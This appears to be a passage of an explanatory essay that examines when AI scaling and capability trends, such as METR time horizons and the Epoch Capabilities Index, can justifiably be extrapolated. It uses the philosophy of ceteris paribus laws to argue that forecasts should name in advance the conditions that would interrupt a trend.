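# When Extrapolating AI Scaling Trends Is Justified, and What Would Signal a Break

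## Three regularities that forecasters extend

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, acquire their abilities in training, when a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts text well. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Between GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the best models of early 2025, training compute grew at least 10,000-fold, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Over the same years, models improved steadily enough that their progress often forms a straight line on suitably chosen axes. Forecasters extend those lines to estimate what AI will be able to do in two or ten years.

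Whether forecasters are justified in extending a scaling trend depends on which trend they mean, since people use "scaling" for three relationships. The first is between a model's prediction error and the compute, data and model size behind it. The second is between what a model can do and its error or compute. The third, which newspapers report, is between what the best models can do and the date.

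### Loss against compute

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A lower loss means better predictions. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise and fall together.

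A scaling law is a fitted curve, usually a power law, for the loss as a function of compute, data or model size. For compute the usual form is

L = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since even the best possible prediction leaves some uncertainty about which word a writer will choose next. The positive constants a and b come from fitting the curve to real training runs. The constant a sets the size of the reducible loss, L − L₀, at a given compute, and b sets how quickly that loss shrinks as compute grows. Training experiments support this form within limits, and the constants depend on how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data.

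An example with invented numbers shows how much compute it takes to progress along such a curve. If b is 0.1 and units are chosen so that one unit of compute leaves a reducible loss of 1.0, reaching a reducible loss of R takes (1/R)^10 units of compute.

| Reducible loss | Compute needed (units) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 3.8 |
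| 0.6 | 165 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 6.2 |

Each row lowers the loss by the same 0.1 but takes more compute than all the rows before it combined. Halving the reducible loss always takes 1,024 times the compute, whether it is the first halving or the fifth. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the regularity, and the scaling law still holds when each extra unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. It would fail if the loss departed from the curve.

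### Two measures of ability

Researchers cannot tell from a model's loss whether the model can repair software, so they test such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because scores start near 0% and a few years later are near 100%. Two measures are designed to stay useful for longer.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model, which the research group Epoch AI estimates from the model's results on many benchmarks; Epoch AI was using 41 by June 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model gets a capability, each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and a computer adjusts all of these together until the formula

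score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

comes as close as it can to the real scores. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In the 2025 data that Epoch AI published, o1-mini scored 47% and DeepSeek-R1 53% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems called OTIS Mock AIME. Their ECIs were 137 and 138, which puts the difficulty of that benchmark in the same neighborhood. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, at particular settings, both scored 87% on it, so on that evidence alone nobody could separate them. On the much harder FrontierMath they scored 20% and 25%. With these and their other results in the fit, their ECIs came out at 144 and 150. The numbers themselves are arbitrary, since Epoch AI fixed the scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5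 at 150, and only differences between models carry meaning.

The time horizon, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, expresses ability in human working time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take a person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, then ran AI agents (models that can take actions with tools) about eight times on each. For every agent they fitted a logistic curve to success against the human time t:

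probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

The constant β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length t at which its probability of success is one half. For OpenAI's o1, h was about 39 minutes. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of around 0.86. At that β, a model with o1's 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 8 minutes and would succeed on about 17% of four-hour tasks.

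METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An AI's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

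### Ability against compute

With a scale for ability in hand, one can ask how much ability a given amount of compute buys. Ho and colleagues used a simple equation:

ability = k × ln(compute) + q

Here q is the quality of the algorithms and data, the part of a model's ability that does not come from compute. Estimating k requires models that differ in little besides compute, and the paper uses three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of ability on the paper's own scale (not the 130-to-150 scale of the published index). On the paper's scale, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was about 0.56. The evidence for this estimate of k is weak, because it comes from only twelve models from one company, and k varied between 0.12 and 0.20 among the three families.

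This finding is separate from the scaling law, which does not guarantee it. Loss could keep falling as the curve predicts while each further reduction produced a smaller or larger gain in ability. Something similar happened in late 2026, when OpenAI's perplexity data departed from their trend while the ECI and MCI, another capability index, stayed on theirs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they produce while working on a problem. If so, two models with the same loss can perform quite differently when both can work at length. The equation above also has no term for compute used after training, and Kwa and colleagues point out that models such as o1 and o3 use more of it when they answer.

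### Ability against the calendar

The capability trend is how the best models' scores change over calendar time. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year.

Models improve from year to year because companies spend more on compute, which lowers the loss, and lower loss brings more ability. Researchers also improve the algorithms. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the power law implies that the reducible loss is multiplied by g^(−b) each year. With b at 0.1 and compute quadrupling annually, the reducible loss falls by about 13% a year. If compute stops growing, g is 1 and this yearly decline stops, even though the scaling law still holds.

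The capability trend also depends on growth in compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that, at constant compute, better algorithms would add about 0.3 of the 0.55 units a year. The remaining 0.25, with k at 0.168, corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold annually. If compute stalled and nothing else changed, the capability trend would therefore fall to a little over half its old slope, even though the scaling law and the compute–ability relationship still held. This is rough arithmetic, and their range for the contribution of algorithms runs from 0.1 to 0.5. The 0.3 also depends on compute, because researchers need it for their experiments.

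Progress can also be faster than a trend's earlier inputs would predict. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as a forecaster would have in September 2024 and found that the following year's results were slightly above it. The likely reason is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### Four things that people call a break

A change of slope is the most consequential kind of break. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined line segments to the best models' abilities and found that the rate of improvement rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69 in April 2024. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, starting from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and doubling every 218 days, models would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) after eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

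A one-off jump moves the line up or down without changing its slope. In the same calculation, halving every time horizon delays the one-month mark by only 0.6 years. With few data points, a jump and a bend are hard to tell apart. In November 2026, dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in a LessWrong post (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). METR had argued against a jump alone. dprkay found that a jump at the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, matched the points quite well. That is one person's reading of a handful of models, but the two readings imply quite different forecasts for 2028.

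A measure can run out of hard questions while models are still improving. On an ordinary benchmark, scores then flatten just below 100%, which a careless reader may mistake for a plateau in AI. Time-horizon estimates instead become very uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide enough to hide a bend of ordinary size in the trend.

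Finally, chart makers may change what they plot. METR replaced its original task suite with a larger one, and in March 2026 it corrected an error in its fitting procedure. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI refits all its scores together whenever new results come in, so an old model's ECI can shift without a retest. Anyone who joins points from before and after such a change may draw a kink that no AI developer caused. Uneven units can also produce such a kink. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 human minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

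Only a lasting change of slope or level is a trend break in AI progress. The other two come from how progress is measured, and can be fixed with a better measuring tool or a consistent data series.

### What rests on the lines

Governments and forecasters already rely on these trends. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat compute trends and scaling laws as having real predictive value. They advise US agencies to decide in advance which observations should make them rethink their plans, such as an AI completing multiweek software projects on its own. The expected date for that depends heavily on which trend forecasters extend. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected a one-month time horizon in around mid-2029. Later that year Ho and colleagues extended the ECI trend, converted the result to a time horizon,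 and got 17 weeks by October 2028. Their trend was steeper, with the time horizon doubling about every five months instead of seven.

Extrapolated trends have also underestimated progress. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. That was already a little above what the long-run trend implied. By early March, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, and Cotra called the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

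The commentator Ramez Naam thinks the error runs in the opposite direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared horizons derived from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures on AI use inside the two companies. At 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of such a gap is unsurprising, since benchmark tasks are tidier than office work. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, horizons at work would trail the extended line by roughly two years, assuming a five-month doubling time. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extended lines predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

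## Generalizations that hold "other things being equal"

Forecasters who extend a capability trend would drop it if a war destroyed the world's chip factories, and most of them, if pressed, would say that the trend continues "other things being equal" or "unless something interferes". Economists have hedged like this for centuries. William Petty wrote in 1662 that if new mines made silver twice as easy to get, corn at ten shillings a bushel would be as cheap as corn at five had been, *caeteris paribus*. The Latin phrase, now usually spelled *ceteris paribus* and shortened to cp, means "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces it through economics and into the philosophy of science, where people have argued since the 1980s about whether a generalization hedged this way still has any content. The answer matters to forecasters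 because nobody can plan around a forecast that no event could contradict.

### False or empty

Philosophers write the general form as "cp, all Fs are Gs", where F and G stand for any two kinds of thing or event. Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, stated the difficulty with an example from physics:

ΔL = k × L₀ × ΔT

A metal bar of length L₀, warmed by ΔT degrees, lengthens by ΔL = kL₀ΔT, where k is a constant for each metal. Taken strictly, this is false, because the bar may not lengthen by that amount if someone hammers one end inward while it warms. Adding "provided that nobody is hammering" doesn't cover a bar encased on four of its six sides in rigid material, and the list of such provisions has no obvious end. Replacing the list with "in the absence of other relevant factors" is no better than saying "the formula holds when it holds", unless there is some way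 of telling which factors are relevant.

Suppose that "something interferes" just means that an F has failed to be a G. Then "all Fs are Gs unless something interferes" means only that all Fs are Gs except those that aren't. That is true for any F and G, whatever the world is like, so nobody learns anything from it. Lange compares someone who makes such a claim to a person who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile and adds an exception after each failure, first "except on this track", then "except on sunny Tuesdays in March", until no claim is left.

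A forecaster who extends Kwa and colleagues' trend faces the same choice. The claim that the time horizon doubles every 207 days is almost certainly false if it covers every future period, since growth will sometimes be faster or slower. Adding "unless something changes the pace" makes the claim compatible with any series of measurements.

### What a theory leaves out

Lange credited the dilemma to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who had reached it by asking how a theory applies to a particular case. Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, imagined breaking a bar magnet in two and hanging the halves from thin threads, close together and at the same height. By the theory of magnetism, they should swing into a straight line. But a strong outside magnetic field could turn them parallel instead, and a draft could spoil the alignment altogether. The theory does not exclude either, so the physicist has to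 assume, usually without saying so, that no factors are at work in this case besides those already taken into account. Hempel called this assumption of completeness a proviso, and he found "ceteris paribus" an unhelpful name for it: "What other things, and equal to what?" An astronomer who predicts the motion of a double star from Newton's theory makes the same kind of assumption, that the gravity between the two stars is the only force on each.

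Hempel thought the proviso could not be replaced with a probability, because the theory of magnetism contains no figure for how often drafts or stray fields occur. Margins of error on AI trends also leave out the probability of outside disturbances. The confidence interval that Kwa and colleagues gave for the doubling time reflects the models and tasks they had measured. It does not include the chance that chips run short in 2028, and further analysis of those measurements would not provide it.

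Scientists are sometimes right to blame a failed prediction on a broken proviso. Before 1846, Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated with Newton's theory. They conjectured that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Calculations that included such a planet matched the observed orbit, and astronomers then found Neptune.

Robert Millikan measured the electric charges on oil drops and found that all were whole multiples of one minimum charge, but Felix Ehrenhaft reported smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust, evaporation or weakening batteries had disturbed the measurements. Ehrenhaft carefully screened out such disturbances and still got deviant results, and nobody fully worked out why. Physicists sided with Millikan because Ehrenhaft's results were not generally reproducible, while Millikan's ideas held up in very different applications. So an unexplained exception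 need not make us abandon a regularity that has a great deal of other support. But Hempel warned that a general policy of blaming failures on some unspecified proviso would deprive a theory of all predictive force. AI capability trends are about seven years old and have much less independent support than Millikan's charge had, so a forecaster has less justification for dismissing an exception.

### Kinds of clause

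People use "other things being equal" for quite different conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, distinguishes comparative clauses from exclusive ones.

A comparative "other things being equal" clause requires other factors to be the same in the two cases compared. For example, other things being equal, a driver with more alcohol in the blood is more likely to have an accident. Similarly, of two models trained by the same methods on the same data, the one with more compute has the lower loss. Researchers can test such a claim without knowing all the other factors by splitting a sample at random and changing one thing in one half, relying on chance to spread the unknown factors about evenly. AI developers can do something similar by changing the compute in training runs and keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. Nobody can run this kind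 of test on calendar time, because each year happens only once.

An exclusive clause requires that disturbing factors be absent. For example, planets move in ellipses, provided that no force except the sun's gravity acts on them appreciably. A scaling example is "the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, provided that no embargo cuts developers off from advanced chips". Some claims need both kinds of clause. For example, rising demand raises the price of bread if the supply of bread stays the same and no government caps the price.

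Forecasts of the capability trend assume that compute keeps growing. Taken literally, "other things being equal" would hold everything except the date fixed, including compute, which would lead to a wrong forecast of slower progress. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright suggested "other things being right" as a better translation of "ceteris paribus", and it suits any trend that depends on growing inputs.

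Exclusive clauses can also be definite or indefinite. A clause is definite if the speaker can list its conditions, as in "water boils at 100 °C if it is pure and the pressure is one atmosphere." The unstated clause in "birds can fly" is indefinite because no list of exceptions, such as penguins and birds that are injured, newly hatched or soaked in oil, would be complete. For AI, "the trend continues if the compute behind the largest training run at least triples every year" is definite, whereas "the trend continues as long as conditions stay favorable" is indefinite.

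Some "other things being equal" clauses look indefinite only because they are stated in the wrong vocabulary. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) pointed out that the list of obstacles for Lange's metal bar is endless only if it avoids the terms of physics. In those terms, the single condition that no external stress acts on the bar's boundary covers hammers, rigid casings and obstacles that nobody has thought of. Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, describes the general method, which is to state what must hold instead of listing every possible obstacle. Forecasters can do the same. A war, an embargo, a wave of bankruptcies and an electricity shortage could all slow AI progress by slowing the growth of compute, and a single condition on that growth covers this effect of all four.

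### Promising that a missing condition exists

For many generalizations nobody has found such a compact condition. Several philosophers have tried to show that these have content all the same.

Jerry Fodor wanted to defend the rough generalizations of psychology. He held that they are incomplete and that a more basic science could in principle complete them. One example is "other things being equal, people who want something and believe they know how to get it will try to get it". The wanting and believing consist in some physical state of the brain. Fodor calls a further condition a completer if it and that brain state together guarantee the attempt, but neither does alone. On the simplest version of his view, the law is true if every physical state that could amount to such wanting and believing has a completer.

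Fodor thought that too strict, since a few of those states might have no completer. He therefore allowed a state to lack a completer for one law if it had completers for many other laws about the same mental condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample to this version, "cp, if a person is thirsty, she will eat salt". Probably no brain state behind thirst has a completer for eating salt, but those states have completers for many other laws about thirst, so the salt law counts as true under Fodor's version. Requiring that enough of the states have completers for the law in question would block this example.

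A worse problem is that completers are so easy to find. James Woodward showed that the law "cp, charged particles accelerate at n meters per second squared" comes out true for every number n, because for any particle, some surrounding field would produce that acceleration. The field and the particle together are sufficient for the acceleration, and neither is sufficient alone. Likewise, some circumstances would make the time horizon double every seven months and others would make it double every seven years, so both forecasts are true "cp". Keil, in *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, concludes that requiring a completer to exist achieves little until someone specifies it independently or gives a finite list of what could defeat the law.

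Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compared a cp clause to a cheque, because whoever asserts the law makes a promise. The promise is that whenever an F fails to be a G, some factor explains the failure, and there is evidence for this factor apart from the failure itself. Astronomers met this standard when they found Neptune. The runner with the excuses does not meet it, because the runner has no evidence that sunny Tuesdays slow anybody down.

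But some absurd laws meet the demand that every exception have an independent explanation. Earman and colleagues observe that many white substances are safe to eat, and that chemists can explain the danger of each one that is not with plenty of independent evidence. So "cp, white substances are safe to eat" passes. Schurz proved that the weakness is general. If every event has a sufficient cause that people can identify independently, then every exception to every generalization has the required explanation, and the demand amounts to little more than the assumption that events have such causes. "If you look to the right, you will see a kangaroo" then qualifies as a cp law, because something explains the absence of a kangaroo whenever there is none. The demand is also too strong where chance plays a real part, since some exceptions have no such cause.

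Suppose the best models' scores stay flat throughout 2027. Some event that year will seem to explain it, such as a late generation of chips, a failed training run, or the departure of a research chief. Reporters who had never seen a benchmark chart could document the event in full. A forecaster who had predicted a rise could blame the flat scores on that event and still believe in the trend. If scores had risen instead, a forecaster who had predicted a plateau could credit an equally well-documented new data center. Forecasters can therefore defend either prediction with independent explanations if they may choose them after seeing the scores.

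### What normally happens, and what a mechanism does

Schurz's own proposal, for biology and the social sciences, was to read the clause as "normally". "Birds normally can fly" implies that most birds can fly, which anyone can test by counting birds. Schurz called such statements normic laws and argued that we should expect the majority to be dependable because organisms survive by keeping themselves within a working range most of the time, and those that could not have died out. Schurz extended the argument to the products of cultural evolution. This reading also excludes oddities such as "cp, there are no clouds in the sky", because the undisturbed case there is far from normal.

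Critics deny that "normally" implies "mostly". Kowalenko notes in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws* that sea turtles have long life spans, although the vast majority die within an hour of hatching. Forecasters have a different problem, because AI's own trend is a single case. Researchers can look up how often technology trends in general have continued, but they cannot measure a frequency from one case. The evolutionary argument does not carry over easily either. Competition may well eliminate AI companies that stop improving their products, but the survivors only have to keep up with one another, which does not fix the doubling time at seven months.

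Strevens argues that an "other things being equal" clause limits a causal claim to cases in which the mechanism the researchers have in mind runs successfully, meaning that its enabling conditions hold, nothing interferes, and nothing undoes the effect. The researchers need not know those conditions. For example, biologists who believe ravens are black might find a gray population and discover decades later that an industrial pollutant had blocked the birds' pigment pathway. They would conclude that the gray ravens had been irrelevant all along, though nobody could have mentioned the pollutant at the time. Strevens calls such hidden conditions opaque. The claim that ravens are black could still be refuted, because it would be false if the birds' natural coloring process made them gray.

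This requires a single mechanism for the researchers to refer to. In 1912, nobody knew why Cepheid stars vary in brightness, but the astronomer Henrietta Leavitt had a group of stars that varied in the same way, and her claim about their periods and brightness concerned whatever made them do so. By contrast, researchers who said "diabetes causes high blood sugar" without knowing of its two types would have been referring to two mechanisms at once, and "hysteria causes insomnia" had no mechanism behind it.

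Strevens also describes a hypothesis that this hedge does not make true. After the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation reliably went with lower unemployment, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. Then inflation and unemployment rose together. A mechanism does link the two in the way the economists thought, provided that people's expectations of inflation stay constant, so a defender might say that the hypothesis was true other things being equal. Strevens answers that it was false, because it was about the forces that actually drove postwar economies, in which expectations could easily change.

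One mechanism could reasonably explain why loss falls with compute in controlled training runs. The capability trend looks more like diabetes, because bigger training runs, better algorithms and longer reasoning when answering all contribute to it, and each could falter for its own reasons. Suppose investors become unwilling to keep paying for more compute, and progress slows. A forecaster who predicted AI progress without making it conditional on constant growth in investment was wrong. The Phillips case also rules out rescuing the forecast by adding that condition afterwards, because investors' willingness to pay was one of the forces behind the trend.

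Strevens accepts that, with an opaque hedge, scientists may not know what their own hypothesis implies about a given case. Researchers can tolerate this because they can find out later, but it is a further drawback for anyone who must decide something now.

### Conditions taken from the data

Kowalenko proposes to find the conditions in the statistical model that researchers used on their data. The main example is smoking in pregnancy. Researchers cannot ethically assign women to smoke, so they compare the babies of smokers and nonsmokers, who differ in other ways too. Multiple regression deals with this by fitting an equation such as

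lung function = β₀ + β₁ × smoking + β₂ × age + β₃ × breathing rate + … + error

in which β₁ estimates the effect of smoking with the other listed factors held fixed in the arithmetic. An Australian team started with 13 factors and kept the five that had significant effects: the baby's age and breathing rate, a family history of asthma, the mother's high blood pressure, and her smoking. Smoking more than ten cigarettes a day lowered one index of the baby's lung function by 0.049. On Kowalenko's reading, "cp" in that finding refers to the other factors in the model. The list is finite, and anyone can test the result on babies who match on those factors. Researchers take everything outside the list to be irrelevant on present evidence. If they later learn otherwise, they revise the list, and the law changes with it.

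A Norwegian team controlled for a different set of variables, including family income and the parents' allergies, and found a drop of 0.04. "Cp" therefore means different things in the Australian and Norwegian results, and its meaning is unclear in the US Surgeon General's summary, which draws on both. Kowalenko admits to having no satisfactory answer to this problem.

Under this proposal, a forecaster who extends a line fitted to time horizons makes an unhedged claim. The fit has one explanatory variable, the date, and no controls, so an "other things being equal" clause would have nothing to refer to. A miss too large to be measurement error therefore counts against the claim. Ho and colleagues' estimate of how ability rises with compute gives the clause slightly more content, because they compared models within the same Llama family. The clause would mean roughly "for models that one company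 builds in much the same way".

Adding variables would help only up to a point, because a regression can't estimate the effect of a factor that never changed in the data. If the compute behind leading models had grown at the same rate in every year on record, the data could not show what happens in a year when compute stays flat. A regression that included compute growth would fit no better than one that left it out, so Kowalenko's method would remove compute growth from the list of conditions.

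### Unfinished claims

Earman and colleagues think the search for cp laws is a mistake. Testing a claim requires deriving a prediction from it. "Cp, all Fs are Gs" does not imply that a given F is a G, or even that it probably is, because other things may not be equal. Suppose one adds the premise that nothing is interfering. If people can check that premise, they may as well replace "cp" with the checkable condition, which gives an ordinary claim without exceptions. If they cannot, the prediction rests on an assumption that nobody can test.

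They do not conclude that doctors and economists talk nonsense. An oncologist who says "cp, smoking causes cancer" can also report that smokers get lung cancer more often than nonsmokers, and that compounds in tobacco smoke turn cells cancerous at a higher rate in the laboratory. Those statements are precise, and researchers know how to test them. On this view, the cp sentence refers imprecisely to these claims, which the speaker can state when asked, and perhaps also expresses a commitment to keep explaining cancer in terms of smoking.

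Clark Glymour objected that two oncologists with different data would then mean different things by "smoking causes cancer" and could not agree on it. Earman and colleagues count a cp law as genuine only if nobody could ever spell out its conditions. Kowalenko criticizes this way of sorting the clauses. Working scientists seldom distinguish what they do not yet know from what nobody could ever know, and Kowalenko points out that they have often learned things their predecessors thought unknowable.

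Lange replies that no rule comes with complete instructions for its own use, so every law depends on some understanding that its users share. "No disturbing factors" is meaningful because physicists agree, before they measure anything, that hammering on the bar counts as disturbing it. They also agree on which factors to leave out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lange later argued that scientists need to mention only interferers that arise often enough, and matter enough, for their purposes. For example, economists may ignore the possibility of a comet destroying all life, even though it would prevent prices from falling when supply rose.

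This seems right about metal bars, where the agreement exists, but it is much less convincing about AI. If a government ordered a pause in the largest training runs, some people would say that an outside event had interrupted the trend, and others that a forecast of AI progress ought to have allowed for politics. People could also disagree about whether reasoning models are an addition from outside or one more of the advances that made up the trend. Forecasters have no common training that settles such questions. Until someone writes the conditions down, Earman and colleagues' description fits AI trends well.

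### Naming the interferers in advance

A forecaster does not have to decide whether ceteris paribus laws exist. Keil argues that ceteris paribus clauses belong in statements about single cases, not in general laws, and Hempel likewise attached each proviso to a particular application of a theory. A forecast is a single case with a start date and an end date, so its list of interfering factors need only cover what could plausibly happen between them.

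"The trend continues unless something interferes" has content only if the forecaster says in advance what would count as interference, and others can check for it without looking at the trend. A forecaster who waits until the trend has bent can always find some documented event to blame, as in the case of the missing kangaroo. If the only evidence of interference is the bend itself, the forecast is true by definition.

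The claim "AI ability keeps rising unless progress stalls" is compatible with any result, even though it names a possible interference in advance. A stall is just a period in which ability does not rise, so the claim amounts to "ability keeps rising unless it does not". It would be true whether scores rose or stayed flat in 2027. "Unless AI hits a wall" and "as long as scaling keeps working" have the same fault, unless the speaker can identify a wall or a failure of scaling by something other than the scores.

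A repaired version might read: "During 2027 the best models gain at least 0.45 units of ability on Ho and colleagues' scale, unless compute for the largest training run grows less than threefold over the year or governments halt large training runs for three months or more." Analysts can check both conditions without benchmark scores, because they can estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, and a government halt would be public. The threshold of 0.45 is based on Ho and colleagues' estimates, which imply a gain of about 0.48 units. Tripling compute should add 0.168 × ln 3, or about 0.18, and better algorithms should add about 0.30.

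| | Gain of 0.45 or more | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at least triples, no halt | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
| Compute less than triples, or a halt | Forecast not tested | Forecast not tested |

The original sentence would count as right in all four cells. The repaired one would fail if algorithms contributed only 0.1 units, the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, because the gain would then be about 0.28 even with both conditions in place. A full-sized gain on slow compute, the lower left cell, would suggest that the forecaster had overrated compute. By Earman and colleagues' reasoning, the repaired sentence is an ordinary conditional rather than a cp statement, which makes it testable.

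Interferers need not come from outside. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws*, discusses the equation that ecologists use for a population of n animals in a habitat that can support K of them:

growth rate = r × n × (1 − n/K)

A cull would break this regularity from outside. But someone who watched a small population and said "it grows exponentially unless something interferes" would be wrong even without a cull, because crowding is part of the process. At 1% of K the animals multiply at 99% of the full rate r, which looks exponential, but at half of K they multiply at half of r. A limited stock of training text could slow AI progress in the same way, so the list of interferers should include such limits as well as embargoes. Fenton-Glynn also points out that a population well below K can shrink without any disturbance if the animals happen to be spread unluckily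 over the habitat, so even a complete list would not justify certainty.

If a factor that wasn't on the list breaks the trend, the forecast was wrong, and the forecaster should say so before adding the factor to next year's list. The factor should also explain something besides the failed forecast, just as Neptune explained both the irregularities in Uranus's orbit and what astronomers later saw through a telescope.

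A forecaster can also pass the test by naming so many interferers that one of them is almost bound to occur. The remedy is to state how likely the conditions are to hold. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they hold, a 90% chance of the predicted gain if they do, and a 30% chance if they do not. The overall chance of the gain is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. If the list is so long that the conditions have only a 20% chance of holding, the overall chance falls to 42%, although the forecaster can still truthfully claim 90% "other things being equal".

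## Shielding, invariance and the step beyond observed data

Forecasters who list in advance what could interfere with a trend must decide what to include. The trend's history is a poor guide because it cannot show the effect of a factor that never changed. Nancy Cartwright starts with whatever produces the regularity and asks what it needs to keep operating.

### Machines that make regularities

Cartwright (1999), in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, argues that reliable regularities are rare and that a stable arrangement of things generates each one. Cartwright calls this arrangement a nomological machine, from the Greek word for law. Its parts have stable capacities, or powers to affect other things, and it behaves regularly when run repeatedly in a stable enough environment. It also needs shielding, which is whatever keeps outside influences from disturbing it.

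A planet's orbit is one of Cartwright's examples. In the simplest version the parts are the sun, of mass M, and one planet, of mass m. Each has the capacity to attract the other, and at a distance r the force between them is

F = GmM/r²

where G is the gravitational constant. The shielding is the absence of any other body massive and close enough to matter. As long as this arrangement lasts, the planet traces the ellipse that Kepler described. Other planets disturb it, so real orbits depart slightly from ellipses, and physicists correct for this by adding the other planets' pull. Cartwright sees the discovery of Neptune in the same way, as a correction to the assumed shielding and not to Newton's principles.

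A cause's capacity to produce an effect does not determine what will happen. Two electrons repel each other, yet a magnetic field can be set up so that they end up closer together than they started. Taxes usually raise prices, but the economist Harold Hotelling showed that in an economy with two related goods, a tax on one can lower its price. The arrangement matters as much as the parts. Resistors and capacitors thrown together in a paper bag will not conduct a current. So even if compute has the capacity to lower a model's loss, we can't infer anything about next year's models without an assumption about how companies will use it.

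Pemberton and Cartwright (2014), in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, describe how a regularity can fail when people apply it elsewhere without examining the machine that generates it. A program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave mothers money and taught them about nutrition, and child malnutrition fell markedly. The same program failed in Bangladesh, where mothers-in-law controlled the family's money and food and men did the shopping, so teaching mothers achieved little. The evidence from Tamil Nadu was good, but it was about families that worked differently.

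Cartwright predicts that anyone who examines a reliable, well-understood regularity will find a machine behind it. This is hard to test because a machine's parts and surroundings need only be stable "enough", so a generous reader could count almost anything as one. The idea is most useful to forecasters as a checklist.

### The machines behind AI's trends

| | Loss against compute | Best models' ability against the date |
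|---|---|---|
| Parts | A network design, a training algorithm, a body of text, chips | AI companies, researchers, chip makers, power suppliers, investors |
| Capacities | The algorithm reduces prediction error, and a larger network can store finer patterns | Investors can pay for compute, and researchers can find better algorithms |
| Arrangement | A recipe for increasing model size and data together | Better models attract money, which pays for the next models |
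| Shielding | Engineers keep the data mixture constant, keep test text out of training and restart faulty runs | Very little, apart from long contracts and chips that companies already own |
| Repetition | Many runs at different sizes | A single history |

The left-hand column describes something like a laboratory experiment, in which engineers build the machine, run it at several sizes and protect it from interference. Its one obvious weak point is the supply of good text. Larger runs need more of it, and a developer who runs out and substitutes something else has changed part of the machine.

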